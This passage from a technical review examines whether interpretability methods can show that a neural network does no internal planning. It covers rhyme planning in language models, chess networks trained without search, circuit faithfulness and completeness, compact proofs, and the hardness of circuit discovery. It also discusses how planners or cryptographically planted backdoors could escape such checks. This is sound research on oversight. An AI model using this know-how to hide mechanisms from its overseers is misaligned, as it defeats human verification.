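Some of the smaller models had part of this mechanism even though they failed the task. The models with four and eight billion weights sometimes had noun features too, and amplifying these also led them to write "an". In a related task, small models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they had worked out the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb. A team that judged these models by their answers alone would have missed this partly developed ability to plan.

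Maar and colleagues ran their own version on all 23 models, with questions whose answers form pairs such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering from one noun towards the other changed the share of "a" and "an" in the expected direction in every model. Steering can succeed in a model that wouldn't choose the right article unaided, so this result doesn't necessarily put the size threshold much lower than Hanna and Ameisen's. The questions were also easier, because Maar and colleagues kept only those that at least two of three small models could answer and put an example of each article in the prompt.

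Their test also has a confound. A vector that steers from "eye" to "heart" also steers from answers that take "an" to answers that take "a", so it could change the article directly, rather than through the noun. They addressed this in a separate experiment on Gemma-3-27B, with questions such as how many keys are left when four out of seven are lost. For that question, steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" instead of "are" in 93% of cases and then "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have carried the number as well as the verb. But across all the test questions with the answer "3", steering changed the number to "1" only 9% of the time, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

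### The null result in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani and colleagues are the only group to report no planning at all. Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet about the carrot with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." For each word before "habit", the researchers looked for a sparse autoencoder feature that promoted a word later in the output. Suppressing the feature also had to change the very next word, change at least one word before the later one, and remove the later one from the output. No feature met all these conditions. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so they concluded that the model improvises.

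Testing every feature would have taken too long. The paper puts the number of tests at about 4.2 million per prompt, but multiplying its own figures (26 layers, 16,000 features per layer and 100 tokens) gives about 42 million. The researchers therefore tested only the features that best explained each next word, usually 20,000 to 30,000 of them. They describe this as a 150-fold reduction, but the corrected total makes it about 1,500-fold. The error doesn't affect their verdict, though it means the search left out more of the network than the paper implies.

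The selected features had to recover only 60% of the model's original output when all the others were turned off. A planning feature could be among those others, or in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The dictionary also covered only the outputs of MLP layers. In Gemma-3-27B, a small group of attention heads carries the rhyme to the line break, and Ma and Rui got no switches when they patched MLP outputs there instead. If Gemma-2-2B carries the rhyme in a similar way, this search could have missed it.

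The first criterion may also be wrong for rhymes, because it tests for a specific word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme as separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. Maar and colleagues found it easy to steer models towards a rhyme family but hard to steer them towards one word. They could shift the probability between "night" and "light" by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Nainani and colleagues found that one group of the features behind "habit" responded to fragments of sound such as "/et/". They interpret these as local cues, but a model that plans a sound and picks the word at the end would also have features like these, and those features could fail a test designed for words.

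The search did have a positive control. Nainani and colleagues applied the same procedure to 60 short programming tasks that the same instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached neither verdict on the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. When it was about to write a comma after the list's name, a feature already promoted the "1" that would later select the second element. After the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

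In another task, a feature for "2" was active well before the model wrote a formula containing *n* + 2. Without that feature, the model switched to a different method that gave wrong answers. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which hasn't had instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. On some of the other six, it planned towards the wrong token.

These results show that Gemma-2-2B is large enough to plan and that the procedure can detect its planning. They are less helpful for judging the couplet, because the planned items in code were single tokens such as "1", "2" and "sort", which suit the first criterion better than a rhyme sound does.

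This null result doesn't necessarily contradict Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal. Their text includes the Gemma 2 family but doesn't list its sizes, and they discuss only Gemma-2-9B individually, so they may not have tested Gemma-2-2B. Even if they did steer Gemma-2-2B successfully at the last word, it could still count as improvising under the criteria that Nainani and colleagues used.

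The null result therefore supports the claim that, for one couplet, the search found no plan for a specific word among the MLP features it examined. It provides almost no evidence about other couplets. Even if the procedure could detect planning in 90% of the couplets that Gemma-2-2B writes, a test on one couplet would miss it 10% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that detectable planning occurs in fewer than 5% of couplets, the researchers would need to test about 60 with no detections. They would also need to show that their procedure can detect a planned sound, for instance by testing it on Gemma-2-9B, where steering has already shown that the rhyme affects the words before it.

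## Planning compiled into learned responses

Suppose that a test left no doubt, and a team could certify that a network runs no search. The network might still act much like a planner, because it could have learned the results of searches that another program ran beforehand. Researchers call this amortized planning. It works as follows:

1. A search procedure goes through a large number of situations and labels each one with its best action, or with a score for every action.
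2. A network learns to predict these labels from the situations alone.
3. The developers discard the search procedure and let the network act on its predictions.

### A chess engine without its search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues did this with chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that uses search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the player's chance of winning after a given move. One copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to do this.

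A transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers then learned to predict the score from the position and the move. During a game, the surrounding software runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score.

Against humans on Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes may hurt it more against programs, that humans tend to resign when they are clearly losing, and that ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. The network can't simply have memorized its answers, because it solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in the training data.

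The table compares it with other players in a tournament between programs.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, choosing by its policy output | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, choosing by its value output | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
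| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer reproduces much of Stockfish's skill, but it is rated 412 points lower, so it would score only about 9% in games against the engine that labelled its data.

"Without search" is also not quite accurate. The software around the network scores every legal move and picks the best, which is a search one move deep. The Lichess games also involved some real search, by Stockfish. Its labels gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues therefore had Stockfish confirm the scores and choose among those moves.

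The network may also look ahead internally, as Leela does on hard puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a transformer could spread the repeated steps of a search across its layers. They compared smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16. This fits their suggestion, but the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, and deeper networks can be better for many other reasons. They studied how the network plays, not its activations, so their results don't show whether it learned to search or to do without searching.

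### Bags of heuristics

A network that doesn't search might instead rely on many simple rules, each sometimes wrong, whose effects add up to a good answer. Interpretability researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

One example is OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million weights that learned from random games of Othello to predict which moves are legal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes a rule in the network's early layers. After a move to A4, if B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's disc". The rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 of these arrangements, and neurons in three of the eight layers identify 75.2% of them almost perfectly. The report's best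 guess is that the network has only independent rules like these, but its evidence does not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside them.

Later work has confirmed part of this account. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found short rules that describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. They then removed the neurons whose rules matched an arrangement that made a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the network can usually predict legal moves without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that it has other mechanisms they haven't found.

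Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic in four language models. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Another might respond to even numbers. The model outputs 158 because only that number gets enough support from these neurons. The researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern, although they required only a 60% overlap between the inputs that fit the pattern and those that activated the neuron most. Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the relevant problems by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%.

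A few months later, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) described an algorithm for addition in two of the same models and a close relative of a third. It found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The point's position along the helix gives the number's size, and its angles on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps give properties such as the last digit. To add two numbers, the models combine the angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

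Both accounts could be right. A neuron that reads the ten-step circle would activate for every answer with a particular last digit, so on its own it would look like a heuristic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still describes the computation as a bag of heuristics. If researchers can describe two-digit addition in both ways, a report that a network uses "heuristics, not search" may depend on whether the researchers examined single neurons or the whole representation.

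None of these tasks requires planning. OthelloGPT, for example, predicts which moves are legal, whether or not they are good. The results show that networks can do well on tasks with strict rules by combining many local responses. They don't show that a network could play grandmaster-level chess this way.

### A lookup table for a maze

A robot that follows a precomputed table is a clear example of what an absence of search implies, because it certainly doesn't search. For a maze on a 10 by 10 grid, a planner works out the shortest route from every square to every other and records the first step of each in a table of 9,900 entries. The robot looks up its current square and its destination and takes the step listed there, without representing any future position.

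The robot nevertheless reaches every destination by a shortest route. If someone pushes it off course, it carries on from its new square, because that square has entries too. It behaves as the planner would on every listed input, so if the planner's destinations are harmful, the robot is as harmful as the planner.

The table fails if someone adds a wall. A planner that could see the wall would find another route, but the robot would keep trying to walk through it. A table covering every arrangement of walls would be too large to store, because there are 180 places for a wall between neighbouring squares, and so 2<sup>180</sup> arrangements, or about 10<sup>54</sup>. A system that handles arbitrary walls therefore has to work out at least part of the route when it runs.

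### From no search to no danger

The table supports a short argument:

1. A system is dangerous if it can steer events towards harmful outcomes in many different situations.
2. A system can do this with learned responses, without searching when it runs.
3. Therefore, showing that a system doesn't search doesn't show that it is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Adding other dangers, such as accidents, to the first premise would only strengthen the conclusion. The second premise is more open to dispute. The maze table satisfies it, but only in a tiny world. The chess network steers games against strong opponents, but it may contain some search. Nobody has produced a system that can pursue goals in the open world and has been shown not to search. *Searching for Searching for Search* accepts the premise anyway, and argues that if it is important to identify search, it is just as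 important to identify a set of heuristics that imitates search.

The same post also gives the main reason to find an absence of search reassuring. Search is especially worrying because it can find extreme strategies that never appeared in training. A network that provably doesn't search should generalize less well, which would make deception less likely. On this view, compiled responses are dangerous only in situations similar to those in training, which developers can at least study in advance.

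Ruoss and colleagues also argue that a network trained on an engine's scores is unlikely to do much better than the engine, and so is unlikely to develop substantial unknown abilities. This is plausible if all the labels come from one known planner, but most networks learn from many sources. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) cites a transformer trained on human games that played better than anyone in its training data, partly because the players' individual mistakes averaged out. Harmful behaviour also need not be new to a language model, because its training text contains many accounts of people deceiving each other.

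### Compiled responses on unfamiliar problems

Mészáros and colleagues tested how far compiled responses generalize. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to imitate Stockfish's preferred moves, using the same games as Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they deleted every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, and every position in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

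The network fully solved 54.7% of puzzles of the deleted kinds, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles, and made a legal move 99.6% of the time. It did much worse on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where most of its moves were still legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice.

The researchers also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, which run a search before each move. Chess960 is ordinary chess with the back-row pieces shuffled at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them.

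| Game | Network's place among six players | Rating relative to the tournament average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | +88 |
| Chess960 | 5th | −110 |
| Horde | 6th | −350 |

This supports the claim that searching programs cope better with unfamiliar problems. But even in Horde, the network won 31 of its 250 games as White and, according to the paper's results table, about 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 for Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.) The network plays worse as the game becomes less familiar, but it keeps some of its skill outside its training data.

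Search also has limits, because a searching system adapts to a new problem only if its model of the rules and its objective still fit. Standard Stockfish can't play the chess variant Horde, because it aims for checkmate and White has no king in Horde. The researchers had to use a version with the variant's rules built in.

Other evidence is less favourable to compiled responses. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how trained networks extrapolate from a small amount of data on a new task. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, should extrapolate in line with Newton's forces. Instead, the networks behaved as if they had developed task-specific heuristics that didn't generalize.

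None of these studies checked whether its networks search internally, so none settles whether the lack of search causes the failures. The results on near-familiar positions are the most troubling for a safety argument, because they mean a developer can't assume that a network without search becomes harmless as soon as it meets something new.

### What broad competence requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how simple a capable agent can be. If an agent does well enough at many goals, each made up of a sequence of smaller ones, one can work out from its choices alone how its environment responds to its actions. The paper calls this a world model.

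The proof uses the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose an action opens a door with an unknown probability. We can ask the agent to try the door 50 times and either succeed at most 20 times or succeed more than 20 times, and have it commit to one of these goals with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely one. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 20, we can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the agent switches goals.

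Let *P* be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some other state, and *P̂* the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. The failure rate *δ* measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.2, for instance, the agent achieves every goal with at least 80% of the highest possible probability.

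If an event has a probability of 50%, a perfect agent that handles goals of 51 steps gives an estimate of that probability within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 75% gives the same accuracy if it handles goals of 201 steps. For a perfect agent that handles goals of two steps, the error bound is 0.71, which is useless because no estimate of a 50% probability can be off by more than 0.5. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

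The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully, fixed probabilities, and a way to get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The bound is also loose for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, the estimate derived from a perfect agent with 51-step goals could be off by six times that amount, so a capable agent may know nothing about unlikely disasters.

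The theorem holds for any agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, so it does not show that capable agents plan. Even a lookup table can contain a world model in this sense. To find out whether a wall separates two neighbouring squares of the maze, one can look up the route from one to the other and check whether its first step goes straight across. The table therefore contains a complete map, although the robot never uses it as one. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

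The theorem covers new goals in an environment that stays the same, so it also doesn't show that compiled responses will carry over to new environments, such as the robot's after somebody adds a wall.

It does show that an agent that can pursue varied goals over many steps has more than disconnected reflexes, even if it doesn't search. Its policy contains most of what a planner would need, and someone else can supply the search. Leela's rating rose from 2292 to 2858 when the software added a tree search around the network. Certifying that a network doesn't search would therefore not cover a product that calls the network repeatedly and compares the results.

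### Whether heuristics and search differ in kind

Many systems fall between the maze table and Stockfish, though the two seem to be different kinds of thing. One can find the shortest route through any maze by marking the destination, then repeatedly marking every open neighbour of a marked square. This single local rule is as simple as one of OthelloGPT's, yet repeating it amounts to a standard search algorithm. The Sokoban network extends its paths in a similar way, one square at a time, and the researchers who studied it at first thought that heuristics might explain what they saw.

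A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* makes this point about programs in general. When a computer runs a loop that checks for legal moves, the processor carries out a long series of local checks, and only their order reveals the algorithm. If a network carries out all the checks at once, that order disappears, and the result could look like a mass of unrelated rules.

The comment suggests counting a set of rules as an algorithm if a short description can generate all of them. This test would classify the maze rule correctly, since the same rule applies at every square. But it would also count the lookup table as an algorithm, because "the first step of the shortest route in this maze" is a short description that generates all 9,900 entries. Any compiled planner has such a description, namely the planner that produced it.

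A better way to distinguish them is by how much of the answer the system computes from the current situation. The table computes none of it. A network with 15 layers that applied the marking rule once per layer could find routes of up to 15 steps in a new maze, and might use stored responses for longer ones. So the difference is one of degree, at least for networks with a fixed number of layers. *Searching for Searching for Search* therefore proposes that researchers look for the separate steps of a search, such as generating, evaluating and eliminating options, instead of a complete search.

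Finding none of those steps would suggest that the network relies heavily on stored responses, and would give some reason to expect it to do worse when the walls move. A developer would still have to test the network on altered situations to learn how far the walls must move before it does worse, because that depends on what training covered.

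## Explaining the whole computation

Testing a network on altered situations covers only those that somebody thinks to try, whereas a complete explanation of its computation would cover every situation. If researchers could account for everything a network does, and nothing in the account represented a future state, that would rule out planning. This standard is hard to meet, and even the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues reverse-engineered still has unlabelled channels.

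### What makes a circuit a good explanation

Researchers usually explain a behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces it. In their study of GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues proposed three standards for circuits. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* examines the formulas behind these standards. Let *M* be the full network, *C* the circuit and *F* a score on the task, such as accuracy. To score the circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it.

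- A circuit is faithful if |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small, so that it does the task about as well as the whole network.
- It is complete if |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| is small for every set *K* of its components, so that the circuit and the network respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both.
- It is minimal if every component *v* matters in some setting, meaning that |*F*(*C*∖(*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large for at least one set *K* of the other components.

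The whole network is always a faithful and complete circuit of itself, but this doesn't explain how the network works. Requiring minimality keeps a circuit small enough to read. Of the three criteria, completeness matters most for showing that a network does no planning, because a faithful circuit can leave out a backup mechanism.

Niels and Iván give an example with three components. A does half of a task, and B1 does the other half while suppressing a backup, B2. The circuit made of A and B1 is perfectly faithful, but removing components reveals that it leaves out B2.

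| Removed | Score of the full network | Score of the circuit {A, B1} |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If B2 were a planner that took over when a simpler rule failed, a team that checked only faithfulness would have certified a network with a planner in it.

Researchers can rarely check completeness fully. A circuit with 30 components, for example, has about a billion subsets, so they test a sample. The definition also calls for removing only components in the circuit. A planner outside the circuit therefore affects the comparison only if it changes the full network's score, and a planner that is rarely active hardly changes an average score.

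Minimality is also flawed, because a component can pass the test without contributing anything. Niels and Iván describe a network in which one component does the whole task, a second always adds 1, and a third always subtracts 1. Removing any one of the three makes the output wrong, so all three pass, even though the network works just as well without the second and third. A component that looks like part of a planner could pass in the same way.

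### Causal scrubbing

A circuit lists parts of a network but doesn't specify what they compute. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what they compute. The researcher specifies which quantities the network is supposed to calculate and which activations carry them, then replaces each activation with one from a randomly chosen input on which that quantity has the same value. Replacements for activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not change performance.

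This approach suits claims of absence, because a hypothesis can state that the network doesn't use something. Suppose a team believes that a language model chooses the middle words of a couplet's second line based on the first line's topic and not its rhyme. While the model predicts those middle words, the team replaces the first line's activations with activations from random lines on the same topic that end in different sounds. If the model had chosen the words to prepare for the rhyme, the replacement should make them less likely. The team doesn't need to know how the model encodes the rhyme, because the replacement scrambles every encoding of it.

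The result can still mislead, because researchers usually report it as the share of performance that survives, averaged over many inputs.

### Why recovering 90% of performance is not enough

Suppose a network answers 10,000 test inputs correctly. It uses simple rules for 9,900 of them and internal planning for the other 100, which the rules alone would get wrong. The table compares three circuits that a team might propose.

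| Circuit | Correct on the 9,900 | Correct on the 100 | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the rules, no planner | 9,000 | 0 | 90% |
| Fewer of the rules, and the planner | 8,900 | 100 | 90% |
| All of the rules, no planner | 9,900 | 0 | 99% |

Two of the circuits recover 90%, but only one contains the planner. A circuit that perfectly captures everything except planning would still score 99%. If the rules happened to give the planned answer in 80 of the 100 planning cases, a circuit without the planner would miss only 20 answers and score 99.8%.

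Faithfulness can even be perfect when the circuit omits the planner. Suppose the network instead gets 100 of the ordinary inputs wrong, and the circuit gets them right because it lacks a component that interferes. Those gains cancel the 100 answers lost with the planner, so *F*(*C*) equals *F*(*M*) although the circuit and the network disagree on 200 inputs. Researchers should therefore count how often the two give the same output, not compare their average scores.

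With that measure, a circuit that agrees with the network on more than 99% of inputs can't have left out a mechanism that changes the output on 1% of them. Ruling out a mechanism that changes the output on one input in a million requires agreement on more than 99.9999%. To show that with 95% confidence, a team would need to test about three million random inputs and find no disagreements, by the rule of three. The result would hold only for inputs of the kind the team sampled.

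The circuit's failures are more informative than its score. In the example, the team could study the 1,000 inputs its circuit gets wrong, since every input on which the planner has a visible effect must be among them.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all possible inputs, instead of estimating accuracy from a sample.

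Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and a residual stream of 32 numbers, with 8,320 weights in total. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all of them learned the same method. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest number gets most of the attention, and the head copies what it attends to.

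An explanation like this never covers everything, so the proof assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose that on some input, the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 2 points over its closest rival. If the unexplained parts can shift that lead by at most 1.5 points, the answer is certainly right. If the researchers can only prove that the shift is at most 2.5 points, they have to count the input as a failure, even if the true shift is 0.1. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs for which they can prove the answer right, so whatever they don't understand loosens the bound.

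A proof has to meet a much stricter standard than an ordinary ablation. When Gross and colleagues set the part of the attention calculation that depends on position to zero, average accuracy barely changed. Most researchers would then ignore that part, but a proof has to include a limit on how much it could reduce accuracy.

There are only 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so Gross and colleagues could also run each network on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network. They compared this method with 101 shorter strategies, and the table shows four of them. The bounds are averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure.

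| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Split the network into its separate paths | 95.31% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up terms | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Full explanation, with a crude limit on one path's errors | 0.0003% | 2 million | 8,000 |

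The second proof needs far fewer cases because attention blends the numbers it reads. To certify the input 9, 40, 17, 22, the proof only has to check inputs that have 40 as the maximum, end in 22, and use at most one of 9 and 17. The third proof also uses the finding that larger numbers get more attention. It groups all the numbers well below the maximum and assumes the worst case for the group.

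Shorter proofs therefore gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger when the explanation fitted the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that worst-case errors multiply. One part of the attention calculation is the product of four matrices, and a single pattern describes that product almost perfectly. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, too loose to be useful. If errors could triple at each layer, an error of 0.001 could reach 59 after ten layers. In practice errors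 mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors, which might make proofs possible for larger networks but could miss planning that happens only rarely.

Testing a language model on every input is not a practical alternative either, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>4,699</sup> different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

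### From a guaranteed score to a claim about mechanism

Proving a lower bound on a network's accuracy does not show how the network gets its answers. Testing every input gives the best bound and requires no knowledge of the mechanism. If two chess networks chose the same move in every position, the same bound would hold for both, even if one looked ahead and the other used an enormous table.

The shorter proofs support a limited claim about mechanism. On every input they certify, they limit the effect of the unexplained parts enough that those parts can't make the answer wrong. If the explained part contains no planning, the network didn't need planning to get that answer right. But the 95.31% bound leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, even though the networks get nearly all of them right. To rule out a planner that matters on 1% of inputs, the bound would have to exceed 99%,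 much as a circuit's agreement with the network would.

An accuracy bound also requires a formal definition of a right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for most requests to an assistant. And a network can plan and still answer correctly, so a planner that agreed with the simpler rules on every tested input would not lower the score.

A proof about the circuit itself would come closer to what a safety argument needs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses tools for verifying neural networks to find circuits with proven guarantees. These guarantees cover continuous ranges of inputs and of the values that researchers patch into the rest of the network, so they hold for every case within those ranges. The paper reports much stronger guarantees than sampling gives. But somebody still has to interpret a proven circuit and judge whether what it computes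 is planning.

### When several explanations fit

That judgement can be difficult even for a single line of arithmetic. Suppose part of a network receives scores *x* and *y* for two possible moves and computes

*x* + ReLU(*y* − *x*)

A simple network might take two scores and output the first plus any amount by which the second exceeds it. The output always equals the larger score. With scores of 3 and 5, for example, it is 3 + 2 = 5. One could say that the network evaluates two options and keeps the better one, which is a small search, or that it starts from a default and adds a correction whenever a cue is positive, which sounds like a heuristic. Both descriptions are exact and complete, and both predict what happens if a researcher changes either score, so explaining more of the computation wouldn't settle whether the network searches.

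Larger networks leave more room for conflicting explanations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can get several circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general result from Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) that many algorithms can match the same network. A single algorithm can also match several parts of the network equally well.

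Finding a planning-free explanation that fits a network's computation perfectly is not enough to certify that the network does no internal planning. A team would also have to show that no equally good explanation involves planning, or give a reason for preferring its own.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter and colleagues went further and asked what happens if researchers put no limits on how an algorithm may correspond to a network. The usual test, which they adapted, works as follows:

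1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate step, such as working out the planned word.
2. Train a reversible map that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and reserve some of these for the intermediate step.
3. Run the network on one input, but replace the reserved coordinates with those from a second input.
4. Convert the coordinates back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

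The share of successful swaps measures how well the algorithm matches the network. Researchers normally allow only linear maps, so they assume that the network stores each quantity along fixed directions.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. They assumed that each layer's activations differ for every input, that for every output each layer has a setting that produces it, and that the network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. They also assumed that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true for text. If the activations identify the input, an unlimited map can itself compute the state the algorithm would be in and relabel the activations as that state. It can then translate each swapped state into activations that produce the required output.

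The experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm being tested first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks a name. With a flexible nonlinear map, it matched even networks that couldn't do the task. It perfectly matched models with random weights, and it also matched the two smallest models, which never learn the task even with full training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for a fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task during training.

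This undermines both claims that a network plans and claims that it doesn't. A planning algorithm and a planning-free one that give the same outputs will both match the network perfectly if unrestricted maps are allowed. If only linear maps are allowed, a failed match shows only that the network doesn't carry out the algorithm in a linear form. Either claim therefore depends on a further claim about how networks store information.

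Even flexible maps can fail to find a match that exists. In a smaller experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of vectors and tested an algorithm that begins by copying the first vector. The match stayed around 50%, even with the nonlinear map. Follow-up tests suggested that the network's activations contained the first vector but the map was too small to extract it.

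One way to choose between maps is to test them on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it did badly, which suggests that it had learned the names rather than a mechanism in the model. A team could check a planning-free explanation the same way, by fitting it on some rhymes or openings and testing it on others. This would reject many artificial matches, but it would not show that the surviving explanation is the only one. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

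### How hard the search is

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as an explanation, finding one might take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyzed how hard it is to answer various questions about circuits in networks made only of MLP layers. One question is whether a circuit of at most a given size reproduces the network's output on one input. Many versions of this question are NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without its running time growing explosively as the network gets larger. A network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible circuits of ten neurons.

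The search remains difficult even when limited to shallow networks, and for some of the questions even approximate answers are infeasible to compute. Claims of absence require answers that hold for all inputs. These can be harder still to get, because the researcher has to find a circuit and then show that no input breaks it. An input made of 100 binary values has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this added difficulty helps to explain why circuits that look faithful on tested inputs often fail on others.

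Some less ambitious problems can be solved efficiently. For example, one can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, though some of its other neurons may do nothing. Such a circuit could help someone control the behaviour, but it reveals little about what else the network contains.

Deliberate concealment is a worse problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, in some kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant structure that no efficient method can detect, even with access to every weight.

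These are worst-case results, and networks produced by ordinary training need not be the worst case. Programs for checking chip designs routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems, because real designs have a regular structure that the programs can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too. The 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained all learned the same mechanism, so proof strategies based on studying one of them worked on the others. A check on another 604 networks with inputs of other lengths also succeeded. Ordinary training also doesn't favour networks that hide a planner, unless the developer penalises networks in which one is detected.

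Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to say what helpful structure those networks have. They add that researchers' practical difficulties with circuits suggest that real problems are at least as hard as the theory implies. The evidence for the opposite view comes mainly from tiny networks trained on simple tasks, so neither side can yet claim much about large language models.

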